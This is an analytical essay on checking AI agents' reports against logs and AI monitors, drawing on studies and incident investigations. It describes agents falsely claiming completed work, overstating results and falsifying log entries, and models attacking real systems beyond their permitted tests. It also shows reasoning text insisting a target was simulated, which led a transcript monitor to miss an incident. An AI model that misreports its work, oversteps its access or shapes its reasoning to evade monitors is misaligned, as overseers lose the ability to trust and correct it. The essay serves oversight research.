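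In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks that no agent could complete as requested, such as reading a file that wouldn't open or downloading one that wasn't available. Any report of completion was therefore false, and the researchers could establish this without a reviewing model. They read the final reports by hand and counted an agent as faithful if it admitted failure or if it used a substitute source and disclosed it.

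Together with tasks that the agents did complete, this produced 3,210 episodes, of which 940 (29%) ended in a false report of completion. An overseer could not use this percentage to estimate how often agents report falsely, because it partly reflects the researchers' decision to repeat some tasks to collect similar numbers of faithful and unfaithful episodes. They also used three small open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, which are much less capable than the agents most developers use.

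To reduce false reports, they trained a simple classifier to estimate, from the numbers the model computes internally at each step, whether the agent was likely to report falsely. When the estimated risk was high, the software told the agent to review what it had obtained and disclose any failure or substitute. This reduced false reports of completion by 40.6% on average. So in many of these cases, the agent had enough information to report accurately but, without the instruction, wrote a false report.

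Larger agents have shown the same fault. Nolan reports that OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that Codex, its coding agent, sometimes falsely claimed to have completed extremely difficult or impossible tasks, such as modifying code that did not exist. The acknowledgement, as Nolan quotes it, gives no rate for these false claims.

### Research and office work

Research often fails, and agents don't always report their failures accurately. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that the agents had never seen. The best result achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, even though the agents ran experiments that cost thousands of dollars. The agents' write-ups nevertheless overstated their results.

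An overstated research result is harder to catch than a missing test run. The log may show that the agent ran every experiment it mentions, but whether the results justify the conclusion depends on how large the improvement was, what the agent compared it with, and whether it would appear again in a repeat experiment. The test shows that capable agents can overstate results on projects where checking them takes expert work, but it covered a single research problem, so it can't show how often research write-ups are wrong.

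Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* draws on the experience of one researcher, who uses agents mainly on tasks that are very difficult or not trivial to check. The researcher thinks this probably makes overselling both more common and more visible. If so, agents' reports on such tasks are less accurate than rates from ordinary coding sessions suggest.

For office work, there is better evidence of how well agents do the work than of how accurately they report it. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models some of Epoch AI's routine tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards Epoch applies to its staff. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. So even good models leave much undone or badly done, which gives them many chances to overstate what they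 finished, but the score doesn't show how often they do.

### Classes with and without a rate

The developer in the invoice example would most like to know how often "All tests pass" is true when the log contains a test run after the last edit, and how often it is true when the log contains none. These rates were 99% and 70% for the invented team, but the studies of real sessions don't report either rate.

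There is still good reason to trust reports backed by a test run. In one of Transluce's examples of accurate reporting, an agent wrote that all 256 tests had passed, and the output in the log showed the same number. A claim that repeats recorded output can go wrong only if the agent copied it wrongly, the test was faulty, or something changed afterwards, whereas a claim without such output could be wrong for any of the usual reasons that code is wrong. This reasoning is based on how the claims arise, and figures for how often each kind is accurate are still missing.

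The table shows what the studies measured for each class of report.

| Class | Is there a rate? | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|
| Any claim in a final report | Yes, but not a usable one | A reviewing model and matching rules found 35.3% unsupported; Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich draw no conclusion from this |
| Action claim | No separate rate | Some claims matched a single command; others, such as "Created PR #117", had no matching action |
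| Outcome claim, verifying action in the log | No | Examples of accurate reports that repeat recorded output |
| Outcome claim, no verifying action in the log | No | Examples such as "All tests pass" after text searches only; nobody knows how many were true |
| Report after the agent kept to its plan | No rate of true claims | The median report was closer to the log than to the plan |
| Report after the agent abandoned much of its plan | No rate of true claims | Reports moved toward the plan as divergence grew (rank correlation 0.55) |
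| Coding session with any overselling | Yes | 34.7% of SWE-chat sessions and 5.7% of Transluce's own, by a reviewing model's verdict |
| Coding session with severe overselling | Yes | 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions and 0.1% of Transluce's own |
| Report that led a developer to object | Only as a share of objections | 22.58% of 16,118 episodes in Tang and colleagues |
| Report on a task the agent could not complete | No natural rate | 940 false reports in a partly balanced set of 3,210 episodes from Xu and colleagues |
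| Research write-up | No | Overstated results on one research problem, according to Owen and Bye |
| Report on office work | No | Hong and colleagues graded the work itself |

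## What does the log show that the agent's report does not?

A developer can see in the invoice job's log whether a test run followed the agent's last edit. The final report may mention the same run, which makes the log a second source for that fact. The log helps most when it doesn't go wrong for the same reasons as the report.

Suppose the agent skips the tests in 1,000 jobs. In 100 of them its report mentions a test run anyway, and in 10 of them a fault in the logging software puts a run in the log that never took place. If these errors have unrelated causes, then

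P(both wrong) = P(report wrong) × P(log wrong) = 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001

A developer who believes a test ran only when both the log and the report include it will be wrong about 1 job, rather than 100, in every 1,000. But if the agent writes both, the same false run can appear in each, and the developer may be wrong about all 100.

Something other than the agent has to write the log. The log also has to contain the actions that matter, and nobody can have altered it since.

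### Who writes the entries

Some records that look like logs are partly written by the agent. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) describes a record in which the agent enters what it intended, which tool it called and what it concluded at each step. One agent reported searching the Montreal region, but the request it had sent named Ashburn. A developer could discover this only from other software's copy of the request.

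Even when the surrounding software writes every log entry, the agent may have written the test whose result is logged, or changed it between runs. If a test fails at 3:10 and passes at 3:13 because the agent edited the test and left the function alone, a reader who misses the edit may think the agent fixed the function. Estes and colleagues want reviewers to be told about such changes.

### What the log leaves out

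Missing log entries matter most for claims that something did not happen, such as "I did not modify the config." Vispute and Kadam propose recording in three places to make such gaps less likely. One program copies the messages between the agent and its tools, another records each command, and a third watches the folders for changes. The third would detect a changed file even if the command that changed it didn't name the file.

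The overseer's software can't record an agent's work when the agent runs on another company's servers and sends back only its results, as a web agent may. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) proposes checking such results directly, for example by fetching every web page the agent cites. This caught 78.4% of invented web addresses in tests, but it can't show what else the agent did.

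Large investigations have gaps too. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on about 1,300 logs of individual agents, but its data still lacked a small fraction of the relevant activity.

From ordinary coding sessions, Yang and colleagues collected 395 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after developers challenged them. For 56 of these claims (14%), the researchers could not determine exactly what was wrong because the records did not establish the relevant state of the work. An overseer who checks a report against a log should expect some claims to remain undecided.

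### Whether anyone has altered it

METR also found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The falsification came from a single incident during a hacking test, so the figure doesn't show how common falsification is in ordinary coding work. But the incident means an overseer can't assume a log is accurate just because software normally writes it.

In the earlier example, the log let the developer tell a real test run from an invented one. But if an agent has falsified some entries and those entries look like the rest, a developer who reads a genuine entry is like Henry, who looks at a real barn in a district full of fake barn fronts. Reading more of the same log may not help. The developer needs some assurance about how the software created and stored the log.

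Vispute and Kadam keep their three records in a folder that the agent can read but not change. In Basu's system, the software surrounding the agent issues a signed receipt for every tool call. It computes the signature from the tool's name, the time, and short codes derived from the input and output, using a secret key that the agent doesn't have. Anyone with the key can repeat the computation, and the result won't match the signature if someone has changed any of these items.

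A signature protects a log entry only after the software has written it. If the software records the wrong output, the false entry will still have a valid signature. Rerunning the tool is one way to catch this, but *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific work, reports that people seldom rerun tools to check whether an agent reasoned from the output its tool actually produced.

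### What a complete log leaves open

If independent software wrote the log of the invoice job, and the log is complete and unaltered, it shows which commands ran and what they printed. That is enough to establish "I ran the tests" but not "All tests pass". *PersonaCodeBench* (2026) notes about its own records that evidence from an earlier version may not establish the state of the delivered code.

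*AgentSWE* (2026) tested whether coding agents can build other agents, and compared their final reports with the logs. Nine reports claimed completion without support. Six of the nine concerned newly created agents, and in four of those six, the coding agent had never run the final version of its code. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that its finished program produced the required output in both trial cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. The log showed several runs, and only comparing it with the delivered file revealed the mismatch. The logs contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure.

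People and models can also misread a check that ran on the right version. In one experiment in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026), all 122 verdicts delivered were correct, but sixteen of the answers misreported facts and eleven others claimed more than was justified. Anyone who scored only the verdicts would have found no errors, just as the developer's count of 45 true reports in 50 did not show which were true only by luck.

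There are other outcomes the software doesn't record. If the agent emails a corrected invoice, the log may show that the mail server accepted the message, but it won't show whether the address was the customer's or whether the message reached them.

Estes and colleagues compared what an agent's log contains with eleven things that code reviewers want to know. They found that a log directly shows only one of them: which agent, model and instructions produced the change. It can't show who has the expertise to judge the change. For most of the others, including whether the checks were adequate and what else the change might affect, it contains signs that a reviewer has to interpret.

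### Matching each claim to a record

Several proposals would have software do part of this checking. Vispute and Kadam propose a program called a reconciler, which compares the agent's own account with the three independent records after each session. It looks for calls that appear in only one of them and for differences in the tool's name or input. Comparing the inputs would catch the Montreal error.

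Suppose the independent records contain 20 calls and the agent's account contains 19, of which 18 match. The account then covers 90% of the calls (18 ÷ 20), leaves out two, and includes one that never took place. The reconciler turns rates like these into a single score between 0 and 1. Vispute and Kadam have tried their system in a preliminary deployment, but they give no results for the score and say they still plan to evaluate it.

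Their reconciler compares structured entries, but a final report consists of sentences. Basu's system therefore requires the agent to label every claim with its source, so that a reader can see how much a receipt can confirm. The labels come from Nyāya, a school of Indian philosophy that classified the ways people come to know things. "You have three emails from Alice" counts as direct perception if a search returned three emails. "Alice seems worried about the deadline" is an inference, and the software can check only that the emails it rests on exist. "There are no emails from Bob" is knowledge of an absence and requires an empty search result.

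Basu tested the system on 1,800 constructed examples, two-thirds of which contained an inserted error. It detected 94.2% of the references to tool calls that never happened, 87.6% of the wrong counts and 91.3% of the false claims that nothing was found. Those are good results for simple errors in short answers, but they don't show how well the system would detect errors that agents make on their own, or how well it would check a claim such as "the invoice function is fixed", which no single receipt contains.

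A link from a claim to a log entry can also mislead. *Fixed-Key Typed Audit Programs* (2026) points out that a citation can identify a passage without tying it to the run that produced the claim. Even a log that nobody can edit, and that preserves the whole history, may not identify which passage supports the claim. The paper proposes binding each claim to a passage, its version, and the ordered record of what the agent had done up to that point. If an agent reported "All tests pass", an overseer could then see if the tests ran before the last edit.

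Yang and colleagues took a random sample from SWE-chat, the collection of developers' recorded sessions, and checked 435 work reports against the session logs. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of the reports (37.24%). They then gave GPT-6 Astra the same reports and logs, with instructions based on the kinds of error found in earlier cases. It scored 93.06% on a scale where 100% means full agreement with the human labels, about 13 percentage points more than the same model scored with a one-line request to look for unfaithful claims. So on real reports, a model can come close to the judgement of people who read the same logs. Neither the people nor the model could detect a false claim about something the logs didn't cover.

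Estes and colleagues suggest attaching to each proposed change a short summary that refers to the log. They have not yet tested this, but they plan to measure how often reviewers approve incorrect changes with and without the summary.

### Reasons and reasoning text

In an example from Vispute and Kadam, two agents investigate the same database failure, and both check the same service at the same step. One is working through the system layer by layer, while the other has noticed a code in the error message that points to this service. Their commands and results are identical, so the logs can't show that their reasons differed.

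The agent's reasoning text may give a reason for an action, but the agent writes this text too, so it is another self-report. The stated reason may fit the action without having caused it. Anthropic relied on such text in July 2026 and had to correct itself in September.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that three of the company's models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during tests of their hacking skills. In each test, the model had to find a piece of hidden information in a fictional company's network. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but someone had set up the test environment wrongly and they did. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed.

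Anthropic said the models had attacked real systems because they believed these were part of the simulation, and called this belief "arguably reasonable". It conceded that Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised its target as real and carried on, but still judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' values. That judgement depended on a false belief having caused the attacks. If it did, better-isolated tests and clearer instructions should prevent most such attacks.

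In September, after finding a fourth incident among its stored transcripts, Anthropic published a longer assessment. It had earlier inferred the models' beliefs from their reasoning text, which regularly called the internet a simulation. It now wrote that it should not have drawn firm conclusions about those beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It concluded that the models had been reckless and that their reasoning had been biased towards treating the internet as simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real.

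### The resampling experiments

Part of the new evidence came from resampling, in which the researchers took the transcript of an incident up to a chosen point, changed something in it, and let the model continue from there many times. Other software supplied simulated results, so nothing reached a real system. If Mythos 5 had acted because it believed the internet was simulated, evidence that the internet was real should have made it act less often.

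When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, the researchers added signs of a real system, such as genuine-looking security certificates. The share of continuations in which the model wrote in its reasoning that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But the model acted outside its permitted environment in about 45% of continuations with or without the added evidence.

Mythos 5 did respond to some evidence. When the researchers inserted a line stating outright that the system was live on the public internet, the model never published the software by the original route, though in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to do so. The results show that the model's expressed doubts had little influence on what it did, but not that it knew all along that it was attacking real systems. Anthropic found no sign that it was aware of misleading anyone.

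A reminder to stay within the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of continuations when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when the model had taken three turns since the reminder. Anthropic suspects that the model continues partly because it has already started, and this cause may not appear in its reasoning text.

In another case, the experiments supported the model's stated reason. Opus 4.7 had written that its target was a real company but part of the exercise. With the transcript unchanged, it interacted with the company's system in about 69% of continuations. Evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, as one would expect. A notice on the system forbidding access reduced the rate to about 23%, mostly harmless reading, and a direct note from the operator reduced it to zero. Its behaviour depended on thinking it had permission, as its reasoning text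 suggested. Nobody could have told from the text alone that the experiments would support Opus 4.7's explanation better than Mythos 5's.

Resampling also changed how an accurate log should be interpreted. The third model, an internal research model, had stopped its attack after recognising that its target was a real company, and in July Anthropic took this as an encouraging sign. When the researchers repeatedly let the model continue from that point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of continuations. The log correctly recorded that the model stopped, but a record of one episode cannot establish how the model generally behaves when it sees that a target is real.

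These experiments have limits. They start from a transcript that already contains harmful actions, which may encourage more of them. The simulated results may not be fully realistic, and other AI models classified most of the outcomes. Anthropic is most confident in comparisons between conditions, such as the change from 11% to 88%, because a classifier that is somewhat too strict or too lenient affects both figures.

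### Asking the model

An overseer could try to learn more by interrupting an agent and asking what it is doing. Anthropic's researchers also tried this, by inserting questions at many points in the Mythos 5 transcript. The model acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of its answers, and in 27% when the question described the answer as a private note that its operators would not read. The model had the same evidence in both cases, so its answers depended partly on who it expected to read them.

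The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, was investigating an incident of its own. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and that the model had taken unauthorised actions online, some of them directed at people who had nothing to do with the test. The institute's first report, which Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, was more careful than Anthropic's July statement about what the model believed. In it, the institute said it was uncertain how far the model had recognised that these people were real.

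*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), published in October, is the institute's fuller investigation. In this incident, the model had been continuing from a summary of its own earlier work that wrongly described real people as simulated. The researchers corrected that description and added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the person the model was targeting was real and unconnected with the test. They gave the model each version of the summary and either let it resume its task in a simulation or asked it whether continuing would cause harm.

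With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that continuing would harm a real person and was outside its task, but it continued the attack in all 25 runs even when it had all 16. An explicit instruction in the summary not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 runs. Five other models also often attacked in situations where they answered, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. For three of them, the gap between answers and actions almost disappeared when the researchers asked only whether the target was real, so the size of the gap depends partly on the question.

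Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the models' arguments that the person was simulated. Mythos 5, for example, found a settings file for an AI coding assistant in the person's project and inferred that the owner was an AI, though many human programmers have such a file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that would let the attack continue. Careless reasoning should sometimes err in the other direction, so this pattern is good evidence that something other than the facts influenced the conclusion.

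Both investigations found that Mythos 5's statements about its situation were a poor guide to its actions. The investigations are not entirely independent, since the two organisations shared findings and studied the same model, and in both cases the task was to attack something. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning text and answers to questions come from the model under study, and that it is unclear how to verify either. Yet they call the reasoning text crucial to understanding the incident. They used it to form the hypothesis that the model had mistaken real people for simulated ones, which they could then test by changing the summary and observing what the model did.

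### What, with what result, and why

Suppose the agent reports that it changed how the invoice function rounds amounts because tax rules require rounding each line separately. A sound log will contain the edit and any test run that followed, with its result. If the log contains no run of the project's own tests on the delivered code, the developer can run them now, which is better than looking for more hints about whether they would pass.

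The developer can look up whether tax rules require this kind of rounding without knowing anything about the agent. It is harder to establish whether the agent changed the rounding for that reason or for another, such as making a failing test pass. A failed test logged just before the edit might make the second explanation more plausible, but the log can't confirm either one, because a claim about why the agent acted is partly a claim about what it would have done in different circumstances. The agent's reasoning text can suggest an answer, and someone with the model, the transcript and the time can test it by resampling.

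The developer needs only the answer to the first question to decide whether to accept today's change. The answer to the second helps predict what the agent is likely to do next. An agent that changes rounding when tax rules require it will probably leave a correct function alone, but one that changes rounding whenever a test fails may break that function.

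## What happens when another AI model reads the log?

A developer can check the invoice job against its log in a few minutes. Nobody could do this for every job in a large collection. The 5,851 sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied contain almost 2.7 million entries, about 460 per session. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes tests that produce thousands of transcripts, many of them as long as dozens of pages. (A transcript is a log that also includes the agent's messages and often its reasoning text.)

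METR's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts from the attack on Hugging Face, and many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A million tokens of English is roughly 750,000 words, which would take about fifty hours to read. The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices. Overseers with too much to read in the time they have use another AI model to review the transcripts.

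### From the event to the overseer

The agent runs the tests or doesn't, the surrounding software writes the log, the reviewing model reads the log and writes a summary, and the overseer reads the summary and forms a belief. Goldman's idea of conditional reliability fits the reviewing model, because even a model that reads the log perfectly will pass on a falsehood if the log contains a test run that never took place.

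Suppose the log is wrong about the test run in 1 job out of 100, the model misreads 5 logs out of 100, and the overseer misunderstands 2 summaries out of 100. If these errors are independent, the share of jobs in which nothing goes wrong is

0.99 × 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.92

So something goes wrong in about 8% of jobs, nearly the sum of the three error rates. If the errors had a shared cause and all fell on the same jobs, perhaps the longest ones, only 5% of jobs would be affected. In a simple chain, then, a shared cause doesn't increase the share of jobs where something goes wrong, and may reduce it.

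Adding a second reviewing model to catch the first one's mistakes helps much less when the same reasoning text can mislead both. Suppose each model misses 10% of false reports. If their misses are independent, both will miss only 1%. But if 8% of false reports come with reasoning text that convinces any model that reads it, both models will miss those, and the second model will only reduce the share of missed reports from 10% to about 8%. An overseer who sees the two models agree may then trust their agreement far more than they should.

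Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a real case in which an agent's reasoning text misled a monitor. Anthropic tested the monitor, which is built on Claude Opus 4.8 and reads transcripts after the event, on transcripts of the company's own incidents. It flagged only about 1% of the actions in the transcript in which Mythos 5 published harmful software, and Anthropic concluded that it would probably have missed the incident. The monitor had accepted Mythos 5's claim to be in a simulation. When the researchers removed the reasoning text and left the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

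Removing the reasoning text would have made monitoring less effective in another of the incidents. The monitor would have caught the internal research model's attack, but probably only because that model's reasoning text described the harm. The monitor flagged nothing when given only the actions and results. An overseer with the budget could have a model read each log twice, with and without the reasoning text, and investigate anything that either reading flags.

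### How often is a flag right?

The value of a flag also depends on how common false reports are. In an invented example, a company's agents complete 10,000 sessions, and 2% of the sessions contain a serious false report. A reviewing model flags 90% of the sessions with a serious false report and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious false report | 180 | 20 | 200 |
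| No serious false report | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 flags are correct, or about 27%. The model rarely flags a clean session, but there are so many clean sessions that its false alarms outnumber its correct flags.

The overseer shouldn't trust a flagged session either. The chance that it contains a serious false report has risen from 2% to 27%. That leaves a 73% chance that it doesn't, well short of the 90% that earlier examples required for justification. So the overseer should suspend judgment and open the log. The overseer then has 670 logs to open instead of 10,000, and reading them correctly would uncover 180 of the 200 false reports.

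Of the 9,330 sessions without a flag, 9,310 are clean, or about 99.8%. The overseer can reasonably believe that any given one of them contains no serious false report, but not that all 9,330 are clean, because 20 aren't. Most of the confidence in a single session comes from the low base rate of serious false reports, since 98% of all sessions, flagged or not, are clean.

Overall accuracy doesn't show how well the reviewing model catches false reports. The model gives the right verdict on 94.9% of sessions, but a program that never flagged anything would be right on about 98% and would catch no false reports.

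More of the same model's flags would be right if it searched for a more common problem. Yang's team found at least one unfaithful claim, serious or not, in 37% of the reports they sampled from real sessions. If the model caught 90% of those reports and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, about 91% of its flags would be right, but only 94% of the unflagged reports would be clean. An overseer therefore can't assume that a flag is as reliable in one team as in another without asking how common false reports are in each. The reference class problem also applies here, because the right base rate for a large untested change may be much higher than the rate for all sessions.

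### Checking claims against a log

The most direct evidence about a reviewing model's mistakes comes from the 99 claims that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked by hand. The model and the human reader both judged whether any action in the log supported each claim.

| | Model: supported | Model: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Human: supported | 29 | 7 |
| Human: unsupported | 37 | 26 |

They agreed on 55 of the 99 claims, or 56%. Some of that agreement would have happened by chance. The model called 67% of the claims supported and the human reader 36%, and two people who gave out verdicts at random at those rates would agree about 45% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

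kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.556 − 0.455) ÷ (1 − 0.455) = 0.185

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

The model's errors mostly favoured the agent. It judged 66 claims to be "supported", but the human reader accepted only 29 of them and rejected 37. If the human reader was correct, the model's "supported" verdicts were right 44% of the time. Its "unsupported" verdicts were more reliable, with 26 right and 7 wrong.

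Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich stratified the sample by the model's verdicts, so these percentages don't describe claims in general. This distorts the 56% more than the 44%, which concerns only claims the model called supported. They also sampled only claims that simple matching rules had failed to settle, which are presumably harder. The 44% is based on just 66 cases, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 33% to 56%.

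The paper doesn't establish why the model was so lenient. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich mention that models sometimes favour text from their own family, and that the model they used to extract claims came from the same family as most of the agents. They planned a comparison with an unrelated model but did not run it.

### Finding a complaint is easier

Tang and colleagues got much better results from a reviewing model on a different task, finding developers' objections. Experts accepted 93% of the sampled records. The model's labels for details such as what had gone wrong and whether anyone fixed it matched the experts' agreed labels 82% of the time on average.

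To find an objection, a model needs to recognise a message in which the developer has already noticed a problem, such as "this still doesn't work", and connect it with what the agent did earlier. The model also had to quote its evidence, and every quotation in the 200 sampled records appeared word for word in the session. To check a claim such as "All tests pass", a model has to work out which of perhaps 59 actions could have verified it, and notice if none did. If the agent never ran the tests, the model has no passage to quote as evidence.

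Even on this easier task, the first pass produced many false alarms. Sometimes the model flagged behaviour that the developer hadn't objected to. In other cases it attributed a fault to the agent when the session didn't contain enough information to establish one.

The labels were also less accurate where they required more interpretation. The model's labels matched the experts' in 96% of cases on whether someone had resolved the problem, but in only 72% on its cause and 64% on how severe the damage was. Before discussing the cases, the experts agreed with each other in only 65% of them on cause and 71% on severity. An overseer should therefore trust a reviewing model more on whether the developer rejected a change than on why the change failed.

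### Explaining a whole log

Overseers often want an account of the whole job, not just a verdict on each claim. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, tested how well a model could give such an account. Their agents answered questions by searching the web, reading documents and running calculations. For 32 logs, human annotators recorded at each step which parts of the question the agent was treating as settled and what evidence it had. For example, if an agent was asked which of two rivers is longer and answered after looking up only one, the annotator would record that it treated the other river's length as settled without evidence.

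The researchers gave the same job to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model, in two ways. In one, they asked it in a single prompt to fill in the whole record. In the other, it worked through the log one step at a time and had to cite an entry for every statement, while ordinary software discarded citations that didn't fit the log. The model's score, the share of items in the human record that it got entirely right, averaged 0.061 with the single prompt and 0.816 with the step-by-step procedure.

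The gap is so large partly because the scoring was strict. One wrong label or citation made a whole item count as wrong, so 0.061 doesn't mean that 94% of what the model wrote was false. But both methods used the same model, which suggests that much of a reviewer's accuracy depends on how the reading is organised. More detailed instructions also helped GPT-6 Astra, a far stronger model, in the test by Yang's team.

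Vineis and colleagues also asked people to rate explanations in ordinary prose. When the model wrote these directly from the log, the raters rejected 46% as unfaithful to what the agent had done, yet rated 73% of the same explanations positively for completeness. An overseer who has only the explanation can judge how complete it seems but can't check it against the log.

A second AI model, used as a judge, was a poor substitute for the human raters. It approved of the overall quality of 83% of the directly written explanations, compared with 22% for the humans. It did better on faithfulness when it could compare each explanation with the record from the step-by-step procedure, rejecting 14 of the 16 explanations that people had rejected. But it rejected about 34 of the 86 explanations in all, based on the published percentages. Measured against the human ratings, only about 41% of its rejections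 were right, while about 96% of the explanations it accepted were faithful. Much as in the invented company's case, the judge's rejections need checking, but its acceptances are mostly sound.

The human comparison covered only 12 questions, and the team that designed the procedure also tested it. Length was also a problem for the single prompt, which asked the model directly for a prose explanation. The model produced none for 99 of 548 logs, even after 20 attempts. Some inputs exceeded 250,000 tokens, but many of the transcripts METR handled were far longer.

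### Logs that nobody opened

A reviewing model can't catch anything in a log it is never given. Anthropic began reviewing its hacking tests on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. By the next day it had identified the three incidents it later disclosed. On 30 July it reported that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and that the three incidents involved six of them.

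This review relied on AI agents to search the records, and it missed the fourth incident because it did not cover a set of transcripts in which models also had internet access. Anthropic found that set in August while gathering material for METR. One of the transcripts contained an attack from January by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Better judgement by the reviewing model would not have helped, because it never received these transcripts.

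Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%. Claude reviewed these, which would have taken a person about 400 years of full-time work at five minutes each. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

For this search to find an incident, the first stage had to select the transcript and Claude had to recognise the incident in it. If the first stage kept 95% of incidents and Claude recognised 90% of those, the search would find about 86%. Anthropic doesn't report either rate. The search found all four known incidents, which is encouraging, but its designers already knew what those four looked like, and a search that catches only half of all incidents would still find four out of four about 6% of the time.

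### METR's analysis agents

METR's investigators knew which transcripts they had, but couldn't read most of them closely. They used GPT-5.6 Sol agents to look for patterns and pick out passages for people to read. These agents often managed large groups of other agents. The work cost about $400,000 in model use and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. METR lists the investigators' heavy dependence on "often-unreliable AI agents" as a limitation.

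Some of the agents' mistakes went unnoticed for a while. One agent left a large amount of data out of a figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators expect that other errors remain. They tried to spot-check the work, but individual passages and the agents' reports were hard to understand without a lot of context.

The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with an innocent-sounding description. The analysis agent's account didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second analysis agent review the case, it went further and suggested that the first account might have made the behaviour sound too concerning, since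 the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

The analysis could also have been deliberately deceptive, because GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that produced it, had run about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR noticed no lies in the analysis but isn't confident that it would have detected them. Using a different model might have reduced this risk, but not the risk of ordinary misreading.

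METR thinks a careful human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, and it is less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can examine themselves. It also thinks the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI agents. That seems right, and it means the findings don't all deserve the same weight. An anecdote that an analysis agent selected and summarised has weaker support than a finding the investigators could check against separate evidence.

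They did have such evidence for how complete their data was. They took 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looked for the action that had posted each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their collection had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. Because the message board was a separate record, if many transcripts had been missing, many messages would have had no known author.

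### When a search finds nothing

METR (2026) also searched its own evaluations, and wrote in a security update that after an initial scan it had "no evidence of any agents hacking third parties" during them. To conclude that neither this scan nor Anthropic's wider search missed anything, we need to know how likely each was to find an incident if there was one.

Suppose, for illustration, that incidents occur independently and that we expect two undiscovered incidents before a search. The chance that there are none is about 14%. If a search that catches 90% of incidents finds nothing, that chance rises to about 82%. If a search that catches only half finds nothing, the chance rises to about 37%. Anthropic's July search found three of the four incidents now known, so it caught at most 75%.

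Why a reviewing model misses incidents matters as well as how many it misses. If it overlooks one in ten at random, a second search will probably find most of those. But if it overlooks every incident in which the agent argued that nothing was real, it can repeat the search many times without finding any of them.

METR found small, obvious falsifications in the transcripts but no subtle or extensive ones. A sufficiently skilful falsification might leave no trace, so the search could not rule one out. METR argues that agents capable of hiding falsifications this well would probably also have left attempts of intermediate skill, and it found none. The argument is reasonable if the agents improved gradually and the analysis agents could recognise such attempts.

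After a search like Anthropic's, an overseer can reasonably believe that any particular transcript is very unlikely to contain a serious incident of the kind Anthropic looked for. That would be true even if several incidents remained, because they would be a tiny fraction of 481 million. To justify believing that none remain, the overseer needs evidence of the search's catch rate.

Reading only the logs a model has flagged can't provide that evidence, since it reveals false alarms but not misses. Reading a few unflagged logs doesn't help much when misses are rare. At the invented company, 20 of the 9,330 unflagged sessions contain a serious false report, so a random sample of 100 would contain none of them about 81% of the time. The company would need to read about 1,400 unflagged logs and find no serious false report to be reasonably sure that the true rate was no higher than 20 in 9,330.

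Planting false reports and counting how many the reviewing model catches would take less work. If it caught 45 out of 50, its catch rate for reports of that kind would plausibly be between 79% and 96%. But the people who write the planted reports have to think of the ways real ones escape notice. Anthropic's monitor could have done well on fifty invented test runs and still have missed Mythos 5, unless one of those runs included an agent that kept insisting its target was simulated.

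## What does a good test score show about an untested use?

If a reviewing model catches 45 of 50 planted false reports, we learn how well it catches reports like those 50. An overseer usually wants to know about other reports, such as next month's or those from a team that has just started using the agent.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) distinguishes two inferences that people draw from test scores. Generalisation goes from the tested cases to untested cases from the same source. It is sound if nobody used the test cases to build the system, the cases are independent draws from one source, and there are enough of them. Extrapolation goes from the tested cases to cases from a different source, and needs extra assumptions about how those cases resemble the tested ones.

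### Shares and rates

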